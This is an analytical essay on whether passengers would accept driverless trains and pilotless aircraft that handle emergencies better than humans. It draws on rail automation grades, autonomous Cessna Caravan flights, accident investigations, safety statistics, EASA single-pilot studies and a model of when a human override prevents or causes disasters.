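# Whether people would accept trains and aircraft with no human in control, if the machine handled emergencies better

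## The question and where automation stands now

In driverless trains and pilotless aircraft, software does the work of the driver or pilot. Driverless metro trains have run since 1981, but no airline flies passengers without pilots. The question, which engineering alone cannot settle, is whether people would travel in such vehicles if they handled emergencies better than any human could, and whether a human should stay in control anyway.

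An airliner that loses thrust in both engines two minutes after take-off is perhaps 900 metres above a city and can only glide, and it loses height with every second of hesitation. A pilot or an automated system has to work out how far it can glide, choose between the runway, another airfield and a stretch of water, try to restart an engine and warn air traffic control. In January 2009 the crew of US Airways Flight 1549 faced this situation and landed on the Hudson River in New York, and everyone on board survived. The landing is still a common argument for human pilots. *Autonomní letectví zažívá boom*, a Czech overview of autonomous flight from CzechCrunch, cites it as proof of how much judgement and improvisation can matter.

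Now suppose that a machine does this better. Its maker has convinced every competent judge that it would save more people than any crew in a double engine failure, a fire, a storm or a jam of the controls. An airline sells seats on an aircraft that has this machine and no cockpit. Would you board? And if the airline kept a pilot on board anyway, should that pilot be able to switch the machine off and fly the aircraft?

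### Acceptance, acceptability and control

Whether people would board is a question of acceptance, which covers whether they ride, tolerate, prefer or refuse something, or say they would. Surveys, experiments and ticket sales all provide evidence about this. Whether the pilot should keep the power to take over is a question of acceptability, which means whether an arrangement is morally justified, regardless of what people say about it. The answers can differ, since passengers might refuse an aircraft that has nothing wrong with it, or crowd onto a cheap one that exposes people on the ground to a risk they never agreed to.

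Researchers do not all use the words this way. *Acceptability of Autonomous Trains in Europe*, a survey of 519 European residents by Borsci, Kusumastuti and colleagues, uses "acceptability" to mean the judgement people form of a technology before they can use it. That judgement is an attitude, so it counts as acceptance here.

A vehicle is under human control if a person can decide what it does, including in an emergency. An override is a form of control that lets a person cancel or replace the machine's action. Supervision is weaker because it only requires somebody to watch. Human presence means that a member of the operator's staff is on board, whether or not they can control the vehicle.

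On driverless metro trains, human presence, control and supervision do not always occur together. London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987, uses driverless trains with an attendant on board. According to *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, the line could technically run with no staff on its trains. On a similar train, an attendant trained to drive from a console would be present and able to take control, but might spend the journey helping passengers and supervise nothing. If the operator instead hired someone only to help passengers and locked the console, passengers would see the same train and uniform, but the attendant would have no more control over the train than the passengers. If the attendant stayed at home while a controller in a distant room watched the train and could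 order it to stop, there would be supervision and some control with no staff on board.

In the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong points out that a person may have formal responsibility without the time, information or technical means to affect the outcome. A pilot with an override switch, a blank display and four seconds to act has only this nominal control. Yi also distinguishes a system's ability to make a decision from its authority to make it. A machine might be the best available judge of where to land, but regulators might still not allow it to choose.

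### Grades of automation on the railway

Railways use a standard scale, the Grade of Automation (GoA), to describe how work is divided between people and machines. The scale comes from an international safety standard for automated urban transport. The Office of Rail and Road reproduces the standard's list of functions, which range from setting a safe route to handling an evacuation. Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research body, describes grades 1 to 4 more plainly. *Automated metros*, a page by the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), gives a tram in street traffic as its example of grade 0.

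| Grade | On board | Who drives | Who handles an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | Driver | Driver, by sight | Driver |
| GoA1 | Driver | Driver, with automatic protection against errors | Driver |
| GoA2 | Driver | System drives and stops the train; driver starts it and watches the track | Driver, who can take over |
| GoA3 | Attendant | System, including departure | Attendant, who can take over |
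| GoA4 | No staff needed | System | System, control-centre staff, or both |

Passengers would probably notice the step from GoA2 to GoA3 most, because the driver's cab is then empty or gone. The step to GoA4 matters more in an emergency because a GoA4 train, unlike trains at lower grades, need not carry anyone who can take control. Europe's Rail describes a GoA4 train as having no staff on board "competent to operate the train", so a steward who cannot drive could still be aboard.

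In an emergency, software can stop a GoA4 ("unattended train operation") train automatically, but people decide much of what happens next. Under the British guidance, a train must brake automatically if it detects a derailment or, where safety calls for obstacle-detection equipment, an obstacle on the line. After stopping for an obstacle, it may not move again until an authorised person has recorded the suspected cause and confirmed that it is safe to continue. If a passenger pulls the alarm between stations, the system alerts controllers, who direct the train to the next suitable stopping point. If a fire alarm goes off, the controller's screen shows the carriage's camera feeds. By the definition above, today's unattended metros are still partly under human control, so they provide stronger evidence about travelling without a driver than about travelling with no human in charge.

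### Autopilots, automatic landing and the second pilot

An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait, and its automation leaves more to the crew than many passengers may think. For nearly all of a journey, an airliner's autopilot can hold a height, speed and heading and follow the route the pilots have entered into the flight computer. It does not decide to divert, negotiate with air traffic control or choose a field to land in if the engines stop. If sensors fail or the aircraft leaves the conditions the autopilot was designed for, it may disconnect, and the pilots then have to fly by hand in already difficult conditions.

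CzechCrunch notes that airliners can land automatically in very poor visibility under certain conditions. The aircraft usually follows radio beams from transmitters beside the runway, so the airport must be suitably equipped. The aircraft and crew must also be approved, and the wind must be within set limits. The pilots choose the runway, set up the approach, lower the flaps and landing gear, and watch throughout, ready to break off the landing. The airliner in the opening case would have no beams to guide it to a river, so it would need a system that could choose a landing place and reach it without power.

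Rules in the United States and Europe require at least two pilots on an airliner. One flies or manages the autopilot while the other monitors, works the radio and reads the checklists. Each can catch the other's mistakes, and if one falls ill the other can land. In an emergency, one pilot has to keep flying while the other deals with the failure. Cockpit crews have shrunk before, as new equipment took over the work of radio operators, navigators and flight engineers. The next step would be single-pilot operation, in which one pilot instead of two flies the airliner for part or all of the flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has studied this arrangement, which would still leave a human in control.

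### Driverless railways in late 2026

Unattended metros are routine. *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), the latest count by the public transport association UITP, lists 60 urban areas with at least one GoA4 (unattended) line at the end of 2023, up from 13 in 2000. These lines totalled 2,279 km, or 11% of the world's metro length, compared with 6% ten years earlier. Their length grew by 75% between 2020 and 2023, mostly in Asia. Shanghai alone had 174 km, and Riyadh has since put six automated lines into service. The metro operator RATP Dev gives a newer total of over 2,300 km and says the length could double by 2030, according to Railway PRO's *Study*. RATP Dev has a commercial interest in automated metros, and its total is barely above UITP's count from before the Riyadh openings, so it is best read as a minimum.

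By these figures, almost nine-tenths of metro length still runs at lower grades of automation. Metros are also easier to automate than main-line railways. UITP counts a system as a metro only if it has an exclusive right-of-way, so road traffic does not cross its tracks. A main-line railway may have level crossings, freight trains on the same rails and long stretches of open country.

To replace the driver on main lines, the specification Europe's Rail describes adds two components to the GoA2 design, one to do the driver's job of watching the line ahead and the other to respond to incidents. Suppliers have tested prototypes in laboratories and then on one train on a section of the Kopidlno line in the Czech Republic, where the demonstration included remote driving past an unprotected level crossing and in response to an obstacle. The European rules that let railways deploy GoA2, a much lower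 level of automation, on a common standard entered into force only in 2023. Intercity passenger trains generally still have a driver in the cab in 2026. Borsci and colleagues note that driverless operation on heavy rail is often still at the trial stage and mainly concerns freight, with Rio Tinto's iron-ore trains in Australia as the best-known example.

### The autonomous Caravan flights

In aviation, the developments of 2026 involve small aircraft and, for now, cargo. Two American companies have fitted automation to the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine propeller aircraft that many freight carriers use.

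In September Joby Aviation, a Californian company better known for its electric air taxi, sent its converted Caravan from California to North Carolina. Accounts of the trip seem to conflict on whether anybody was in the cockpit. The headline of TechSpot's *Joby just flew a plane 3,199 miles across the US* (2026) includes "no pilot at the controls", which a hurried reader could take to mean that nobody was on board, but the article's summary mentions a safety pilot on the aircraft. Joby's own statement, *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026), was published early in the trip and is vague about who was on board. It describes a pilot on the ground who serves as pilot in command and a monitoring pilot on board "for select operations".

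Later reports by Ryan (2026), in *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast*, and Szondy (2026), in *Historic first US coast-to-coast autonomous flight completed*, clarify that a safety pilot was on board but made no control inputs. Ryan gives the distance as 3,199 miles (5,148 km). Case, in *‘First’ trans-USA autonomous flight*, describes a series of flights on which the Caravan taxied, took off, changed course around thunderstorms and landed at one airport after another, while the pilot on the ground, at times 3,738 km away, spoke to air traffic control and could update the flight plan.

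Software flew the aircraft on the crossing, but a person on the ground supervised it and could redirect it, and a pilot on board could override it. Human control was available for the whole 3,199 miles, though the pilot on board never needed to use it. The crossing provides fairly good evidence about ordinary flying in mixed traffic and weather, but almost none about emergencies, because the published accounts describe no engine failure or comparable crisis.

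The other company, Reliable Robotics, announced in March that it will use autonomous cargo aircraft to connect Albuquerque with communities in the Four Corners region, under a trial programme of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) (Reliable Robotics, 2026). The US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Visits Reliable Robotics* (2026) lists the project among eight such trials. Daleo's *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* (2026) reports that flights had begun at Albuquerque's main airport by 22 October, and that the company said its Cessna Caravan had taxied, taken off and landed autonomously.

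Reliable had already flown a Caravan with an empty cockpit some years earlier. A remote pilot supervised from 50 miles away, according to the company's announcement, published by AviationPros as *Reliable Robotics Flies Large Cargo Aircraft with No One on Board*. Aviation Week's *Reliable Robotics Marks First Caravan Flight Without Pilot* reports that the flight lasted about 12 minutes, including taxiing, with observers on the ground and four FAA inspectors present.

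Even the company's commercial plan keeps a human in charge. CzechCrunch reports that the company's first product leaves the pilot in the cockpit with a touchscreen, and that the company expects regulators to certify it within 18 to 24 months. Moving the pilot to a control centre on the ground is at least three years off. A Boeing subsidiary is also developing an electric autonomous aircraft for passengers, and Yi expects that air taxis may be among the first passenger aircraft to fly without an onboard pilot making or supervising every decision.

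### Why suppose a perfect emergency machine

That a machine would handle all emergencies better than people do is a supposition. Nobody has shown it for trains or aircraft, and nothing in the record so far comes close. Regulators do not ask for it either. The Office of Rail and Road wants an automated railway to achieve an outcome "at least as good as" that of a railway with human drivers and signallers.

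Supposing that the machine handles emergencies better is useful because it removes the safety objection. Asked why an aircraft should have a pilot, most people would first say that something might go wrong. That objection is sound as long as pilots do better in a crisis, or nobody knows who does. If the machine does better, anyone who still wants a pilot needs another reason. One may be algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs as well as a human or better. Another may be worry about a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly hold anyone responsible because a machine made the decision. A third may be the loss of shared danger, since a pilot on board would suffer the same accident as the passengers, but a controller at a desk would not. Some of these reasons may be good and others mere habit, but it is hard to tell which until the safety objection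 is set aside.

In a moral argument, one can assume that the machine handles emergencies better and work out what follows. This assumption is less useful for predicting whether people would accept the machine, because passengers have only the airline's word that it is better. They may refuse to travel because they don't believe the claim, in which case they are still worried about safety. Studies of acceptance therefore have to establish what people believed about the machine as well as what they chose.

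It also matters whether the machine is better on average or in every emergency. A machine that is better on average may still do worse than a human crew in some emergencies, and a pilot with an override could then save the aircraft. An override can never improve the outcome if the machine is better in every emergency.

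## What it means to be better than humans in an emergency

An airline that calls its machine better than any crew in an emergency could mean that fewer people die on average, that the machine does better in every kind of emergency, or that it is never wrong.

A machine can be better than a human driver on average but not in every kind of emergency. An unattended metro, for example, may face obstacles on the track and fires in tunnels. When there is an obstacle, the train should brake as early as possible, and a machine with good sensors brakes earlier than a driver. In a tunnel fire, stopping at once can be the worst choice, because passengers can get out far more easily if the train reaches the next station. Suppose the machine sometimes stops in the tunnel when a driver would have carried on. The figures below are invented.

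| Kind of emergency | Number | Deaths with drivers | Deaths with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on the track | 900 | 90 | 30 |
| Fire in a tunnel | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 110 | 70 |

The machine saves 40 lives overall. But 40 people die in the fires instead of 20, so at least 20 of them would have lived with a driver. They are different people from those the machine saved at the obstacles, and how much that matters morally is a separate question.

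Even if the maker corrects the fault and the machine now does better in fires too, it may still lose a train that a driver would have brought out, because a lower death rate in tunnel fires is an average over many fires. To rule this out, the machine would have to take the best available action every time. It would then lose an aircraft or train only when nobody could have saved it.

Whether a machine counts as better than humans also depends on how finely one divides emergencies into kinds. "Engine failure" can mean losing one engine or two, over a city or an ocean, with working or misleading instruments. Narrower categories make it more likely that the machine does worse than people in at least one of them, and leave fewer cases in each to test its performance.

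### The failures that crews put right

People who want pilots out of the cockpit often start from the statistic that human error plays a part in up to 80% of aviation accidents. They reason that if people cause most accidents, aircraft without pilots should have far fewer. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), a report for NASA, gives the example of the ride-hailing company Uber, which cited pilot error when it argued that air taxi operators would want full autonomy "as quickly as possible".

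The statistic covers only flights that ended in an accident, so it leaves out the failures that crews handled safely, which a machine would also have to handle. Holbrook and colleagues compare this gap with a problem from the Second World War, when the Allies plotted the bullet holes on returning aircraft to decide where to add armour. Abraham Wald pointed out that the armour belonged where the returning aircraft had no holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. Aviation has the opposite gap, because investigators study accidents and hardly anyone studies the many flights that crews kept safe.

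In a set of slides, *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook (2019) roughly estimated how often crews manage an aircraft malfunction without an accident. Jets made 244 million departures worldwide between 2007 and 2016 and had 388 accidents. If human error played a part in 80% of these, it contributed to 310. A working group on cockpit automation had reported that crews deal with a malfunction on 20% of normal flights, which makes 48.8 million of the flights that ended without an accident. For every accident involving human error, there were therefore about 157,000 flights with a malfunction that the crew managed.

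A NASA team used this ratio in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the magazine of the Air Line Pilots Association, a union that campaigns against smaller crews. The team wrote that pilots had "intervened to keep flights safe" that many times for each such accident. This overstates Holbrook's calculation, which he called a thought experiment, because it counts malfunctions that crews managed, many of them surely minor, rather than accidents they averted. The calculation also applies percentages from separate studies to all the world's jets. Its 80% figure is the top of a 70–80% range that includes military flying, although using 70% would raise the ratio to about 180,000.

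The ratio is more useful as a test for the machine. Suppose a machine prevented all 310 accidents involving human error but turned one in 157,000 of the managed malfunctions into an accident. It would cause about 310 new accidents and be no safer than the crews. Nobody knows whether a machine could stay below that rate, because airlines and regulators have rarely collected data on how crews correct problems. The 80% statistic therefore cannot show that a machine would reduce deaths even on average.

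Crews also prevent some emergencies. The pilots whom Holbrook and colleagues interviewed described asking for another runway before the weather worsened, or preparing to break off a landing if the aircraft ahead was slow to leave the runway. These flights are not counted among the 48.8 million, because nothing had malfunctioned. A machine could handle emergencies better than any crew and still kill more people if it got into them more often.

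An engineer also cannot reproduce what pilots do simply by copying the rule book. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million arrivals at 32 American airports, in which only 12.4% of flights kept fully to the published heights and routes. Some of the others may have deviated to avoid storms and some for no good reason. Flight tracks alone do not show the reason, which a designer would need to know to decide which deviations to build in.

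### Three flights, three different lessons

The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on US Airways Flight 1549 supports the case for human pilots, but it also shows that software helped. Geese knocked out both engines, leaving the crew about three and a half minutes before the aircraft reached the water. The checklist for a double engine failure was written for a much greater height, and they did not have time to finish it. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, well before the checklist called for it. This maintained electrical power, which kept the software that prevents an Airbus from stalling (losing lift because it is flying too slowly or with its nose too high) running. He relied on that software in the last seconds above the river.

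The investigators also asked pilots to fly the emergency in a simulator. Those who turned back towards an airport immediately after the bird strike landed safely in 8 of 15 attempts. One pilot waited 35 seconds before turning, to allow for the time a real crew needs to understand the failure and decide what to do, and that attempt failed. The board concluded that the river had offered the best chance of survival. But a machine would not need 35 seconds, and it might have been able to reach a runway if it had recognised at once that the thrust was permanently lost. The flight is therefore good evidence that a crew can improvise under pressure, but weaker evidence that a machine would have done worse.

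On Air France Flight 447, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in June 2009, the crew stalled an Airbus A330 that could still fly. According to the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. If the pilots had held the nose and engine power roughly where they were, the aircraft would have kept flying. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never recovered from the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

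A machine that kept flying steadily would have saved the people on Air France Flight 447. The aircraft's automation in 2009 did not do this, and the crisis began when it handed control to the pilots. Its stall warning also stopped when the measured speed became very low, and sounded again when the pilots lowered the nose, which was the correct response. The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, examined other flights on which similar aircraft had lost their airspeed readings and the crews had kept control. Accident statistics include Flight 447 but not those flights.

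In March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 waited until the captain had left the cockpit, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The autopilot followed that setting, and about ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps with 150 people on board. The aircraft had no technical failure, and the BEA concluded that the co-pilot had acted deliberately. An aircraft that took no commands from a pilot would have been safe from him, but not from somebody who broke into its software or its link to the ground.

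A machine that could handle the loss of airspeed readings on Air France Flight 447, and that gave no pilot the power to crash Germanwings Flight 9525, would have saved the 378 people on those two aircraft. Even if it had lost all 155 people on US Airways Flight 1549, fewer people would have died across the three flights. The machine would then be better on average but worse in the emergency for which people most admire pilots. However, the average depends on how often each kind of emergency happens, which can't be worked out from three famous flights.

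### How many flights would prove it

Suppose a machine makes *n* flights without a fatal accident. If its true rate of fatal accidents is *p* per flight, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

The machine's record must then be compared with the human one. Holbrook and colleagues put the chance of being in a fatal accident on a commercial passenger jet at one in 5 million flights. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in 5.8 million, up from one fatal accident in 2023. The yearly rate varies a lot because fatal accidents are so rare, so one in 5 million is a reasonable round figure.

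The machine would need to complete 15 million flights without a fatal accident to show that it is no worse than crews, since 3 divided by 15 million is one in 5 million, the crews' fatal accident rate. It would need 30 million to show that it is at least twice as safe. Any fatal accidents during the trial would raise both numbers.

| Fatal accidents in the trial | Flights to show the machine is no worse | Flights to show it is twice as safe |
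|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 million | 30 million |
| 1 | 24 million | 47 million |
| 2 | 31 million | 63 million |

A hundred airliners making four flights a day would take just over a century to complete 15 million flights, and a thousand would take ten years. Even a machine that was twice as safe as crews, with one fatal accident in 10 million flights, would have only a 22% chance of passing the test by completing 15 million flights without one.

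Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that a safety measure can take up to six years to have a visible effect on accident figures in a system about as safe as today's airlines. By then so much else has changed that nobody can say which change made the difference. A maker that updated its software every few months would have to argue that flights before each update still counted as evidence of its safety. It could instead count near misses, which are more common, but it would then have to show that near misses with a machine lead to deaths as often as near misses with a crew.

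A machine that handles emergencies better than crews on average may still be worse at some kinds, so to claim that it is better at every kind, its maker has to test each one separately. If a machine handles *n* cases without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If crews fail in 1% of cases of some emergency, the machine therefore needs about 300 such cases without a failure to show that it is better. Ten such kinds would need about 3,000 cases. Airlines cannot supply 300 double engine failures after take-off, and nobody would cause them with passengers on board. No number of successes could prove that a machine never fails, since 3/*n* never reaches zero.

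### What simulators can replace

A simulator can run the 300 double engine failures in an afternoon, without risk to anyone. It can also give a crew and a machine the same emergency, with the same wind, height and fault, which almost never happens in real flying. To estimate the overall accident rate, an analyst can then multiply how often each kind of emergency occurs in service by how often the machine fails at it in the simulator, and add up the results.

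The sum includes only the emergencies that someone listed. The simulator does not contain faults the designers did not think of, and people expect a human to be most useful in those cases. The runs also have to differ in ways that matter. Three hundred runs of one engine failure with slightly different winds are closer to a single test repeated 300 times than to 300 independent tests.

The simulated aircraft also has to behave like the real one. After Flight 447, the BEA recommended that simulators reproduce abnormal situations more faithfully. Pilots behave differently in a simulator because they know that something is about to go wrong. In the tests after Flight 1549, for example, the pilots who turned back at once already knew that both engines had failed. A comparison that left out the time a real crew loses to surprise would be biased in favour of the crew, not the machine.

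### The European study of flying with one pilot

The most thorough recent attempt to measure what a pilot contributes concerns a much smaller change than removing the whole crew. Aircraft manufacturers had approached the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) about flying large airliners with fewer pilots, and EASA set up a project to study two arrangements. One was to have a single pilot for the whole flight. The other was "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Either arrangement had to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots. Dutch and German aerospace research centres did the work, using interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots, reviews of earlier research and two simulator experiments.

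*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the larger experiment. Nine crews each flew two emergencies in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The captain left the cockpit to "rest", and the other pilot, usually a first officer, stayed at the controls. In one emergency, a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover and then became critical, while worsening weather closed Lisbon, the most likely diversion airport. In the other, one hydraulic system overheated and a second lost fluid just as the captain came back. The returning captain could not act or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call, a rule meant to allow for grogginess after sleep.

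The lone pilots understood the hydraulic failures well, and most found the workload bearable. They had more trouble choosing where to land. In eight of the 18 runs the pilot began a diversion without waiting for the captain, and in four of these the crew later changed airports. One pilot chose Lisbon without noticing that it had closed. Another kept flying towards Iceland to wait for the captain, despite an alert to land as soon as possible. Many of the captains did not wait the full 15 minutes before helping, so the runs probably understate a lone pilot's workload.

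In the smaller experiment, reported in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia"* (2025), Rutten, Fischer and colleagues brought five crews to an Airbus A320 simulator at three in the morning and let one pilot in each crew sleep. Three crews had to wake the sleeper early and faced an engine fire three minutes later. The other two faced the fire long after a planned awakening. The researchers found no difference in how quickly the crews dealt with it. But in one of the first three crews, the pilot who had just woken judged himself unfit to act, and his colleague did everything alone.

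These numbers are far too small to establish a failure rate, and the researchers don't claim that they carry statistical weight. Even if nine out of nine crews had handled an emergency perfectly, the true failure rate could have been as high as 28%. The A350 runs also stopped once the crew had decided where to divert, so nobody had to land the damaged aircraft. The experiments could, however, uncover problems, such as a poor choice of airport with no colleague there to question it.

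*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) examined the emergencies and routine events of a flight one by one. It concluded that one pilot in the cruise "can currently not be demonstrated" to be as safe as two. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague in the next seat had fallen ill, and the report found no instrument that does this as well. Systems that can land a light aircraft if its pilot collapses are already in service, but they do not solve the problem of noticing a pilot who is only confused. The report also found nothing to replace the second pilot's checks on the first, and no solution for toilet breaks. Pilots can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, but a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet leaves a sleeping pilot only 15 to 30 seconds to wake up and put on a mask.

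EASA commissioned a separate report on flights with one pilot throughout, which drew on the rest of the project, earlier research and existing single-pilot flying in smaller aircraft. According to *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), an article in the aviation publication AIN, the agency needs more research and new technology before it can recommend such flights.

The researchers did not show that flying with one pilot is less safe. They took today's cockpit as their reference, and manufacturers had not given them details of the new systems meant to support a lone pilot. Sleep, illness and toilet breaks are problems only for an aircraft that depends on a human, so an aircraft with one pilot could turn out to be more dangerous than either one with two pilots or a fully automatic one. A machine in sole charge would still need something to catch its mistakes, though, and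 a second copy of the same software might make the same ones.

### Certifying a system that learns

Regulators approve aircraft without waiting for millions of flights. American and European rules require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be extremely improbable, which official guidance puts at about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours without such a failure to show this through flight experience alone. Instead, its engineers calculate how faults in different parts could combine, and they follow a strict process for writing software, tracing each piece of code to a written requirement and testing it.

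This works badly for a neural network, a program that gets its behaviour from training examples rather than written instructions. A network might learn to recognise a field or a stretch of river where an aircraft could land. Its makers can state what it should do and count its mistakes on test images, but they cannot identify which part of the network meets a given requirement or list in advance the scenes it will misjudge. The test images may also contain very few real emergencies.

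The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for artificial intelligence distinguishes learned systems from learning ones. A learned system stops changing before it enters service, so the regulator can test the version that will fly. A learning system keeps changing in service, so by the time an emergency occurs it may differ from the system the regulator approved. EASA's machine-learning guidance from the same year covers systems trained in advance that assist people or work alongside them, but does not yet cover systems that learn in service or act without a human.

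One partial solution is to have a simple conventional program override the network by rejecting any command outside fixed limits. Engineers can certify this program by the usual methods, and it makes the network much safer in ordinary flight. But an emergency may require the aircraft to exceed those limits. A program that allowed landings only on runways would have prevented the network from landing the aircraft on the Hudson.

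If the network causes an accident, its makers can retrain it on what went wrong. Every aircraft in the fleet then gets the correction, which an airline can't achieve by retraining one pilot. But retraining can also change what the network does in situations it used to handle well, so the regulator has to decide how much of the evidence from before the retraining still applies.

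## Whether a human override helps when the machine is better

Most plans for automated trains and aircraft compromise by letting a person overrule the machine. That person can correct the machine's mistakes but can also interfere when it is right. As the machine improves, the person has fewer mistakes to correct but just as many chances to interfere.

### When an override prevents more disasters than it causes

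Suppose a machine gets a share *m* of emergencies wrong, and each of these ends in disaster unless a human steps in. The human rescues such a case with probability *c*. When the machine is right, the human overrules it anyway with probability *w*, and doing so ends in disaster with probability *h*. Without an override, a share *m* of emergencies ends in disaster. With one, the share is *m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*)·*w*·*h*, so the override helps only if

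*m*·*c* > (1 − *m*)·*w*·*h*

The left side gives the disasters the human prevents, and the right side gives those the human causes. Suppose a pilot rescues half the cases the machine gets wrong (*c* = 0.5), overrules a correct machine once in 100 emergencies (*w* = 0.01) and causes a disaster in a fifth of those overrides (*h* = 0.2).

| Emergencies the machine gets wrong | Disasters per 1,000 emergencies, no override | Disasters per 1,000 emergencies, with override |
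|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 7 |
| 1 in 250 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 2.5 |
| None | 0 | 2 |

The override breaks even when the machine makes about one error in 250 emergencies. At one error in 1,000, the override more than doubles the number of disasters. In 10,000 emergencies, such a machine makes ten mistakes, and the pilot corrects five of them. But the pilot also overrules it in about 1% of the 9,990 emergencies it was handling correctly, or about 100, and about 20 of those end in disaster. If the machine never makes a mistake, an override can only do harm or, if nobody uses it, have no effect.

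Nobody has measured these values, because the emergency machine does not yet exist, so how the break-even point changes with them is more useful than its exact value. If the pilot rescues only one in ten of the machine's failures instead of half, the break-even point moves to about one error in 50, and the override does harm even with a fairly poor machine. A pilot who intervenes more readily will catch more of the machine's errors but also overrule it more often when it is right, so *c* and *w* tend to rise together. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, by Sheridan and Parasuraman, sets out a similar test for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The test compares how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, taking into account how common failures are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

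An override can still be worth having when the machine is better than the crew. Suppose that in 1,000 emergencies, crews alone would lose 50 aircraft, the machine alone would lose 10, and the machine with a human override would lose 7. The override helps only if the pilot can tell the machine's mistakes from its correct decisions. A pilot who gets the same false airspeed reading as the machine may well make the same mistake.

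The calculation favours an override more on the railway, if all it can do is stop the train. A needless stop is usually just a nuisance, except in a tunnel fire. If one needless stop in 100 led to disaster, the override would help as long as the machine mishandled more than about one emergency in 5,000.

### Failures nobody foresaw, and attacks

Tests that leave out unforeseen emergencies can make *m* look too low. Suppose a machine fails in one in 1,000 foreseen emergencies, but one in 100 emergencies is unforeseen, and the machine fails in half of those. Its true error rate is then about 6 in 1,000. The override reduces disasters from 6 to 5 per 1,000 emergencies, although based on the tests, it would appear to raise them from 1 to 2.5. This assumes the pilot would also prevent disaster in half of the unforeseen emergencies that the machine fails to handle, which is generous, since pilots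 have not trained for them either.

A cyberattack is harder to fit into the formula. An attacker who controlled the software could make it fail on purpose, perhaps in every aircraft of a fleet on the same day, and the error rate in normal service would give no warning. An override independent of that software could then save many people, but it would be difficult to build. On a modern fly-by-wire airliner, computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, and the pilot cannot simply bypass them. If the person with the override is on the ground, the radio link gives an attacker another way into the system.

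The person with the override may also be the attacker, as on Germanwings Flight 9525, which the co-pilot deliberately flew into a mountain. A manufacturer could reduce this danger by limiting the override, for example by letting pilots choose another runway but not descend into a mountain. But tighter limits also leave pilots less able to respond to emergencies the designers did not foresee, and those emergencies are the best reason for having an override.

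### How supervision dulls the skills an emergency needs

The example assumed that a pilot recovers from half of the machine's failures. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives reasons to expect this share to fall as machines improve. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. She observed that designers who think operators are unreliable try to automate the job, but leave operators the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate. The operators then have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

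Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few smooth actions, while someone out of practice overshoots and may not know whether a strange response comes from the fault or from their own handling. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, so the job demands more skill than usual. They also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for the process. A pilot who suddenly has to take over, as on Air France Flight 447, doesn't have that time.

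Monitoring is also difficult. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect the event, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. And if a company installs a computer because it decides faster than people and takes more into account, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them, and an operator can at most judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The problem would be worse with a machine that handled emergencies better than any human, because some of its best decisions would be ones no pilot would have made. Those decisions would look like mistakes to a pilot, so *w* could rise as the machine improved.

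Bainbridge's advice depended on whether operators can shut a process down. If shutdown is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. An aircraft in flight can't be shut down and has to be kept stable. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was essential, and that if nobody could provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, the system should not be built. With slower failures, a manual response might give operators more time, provided they practise it often in a simulator. The most reliable automated systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to act.

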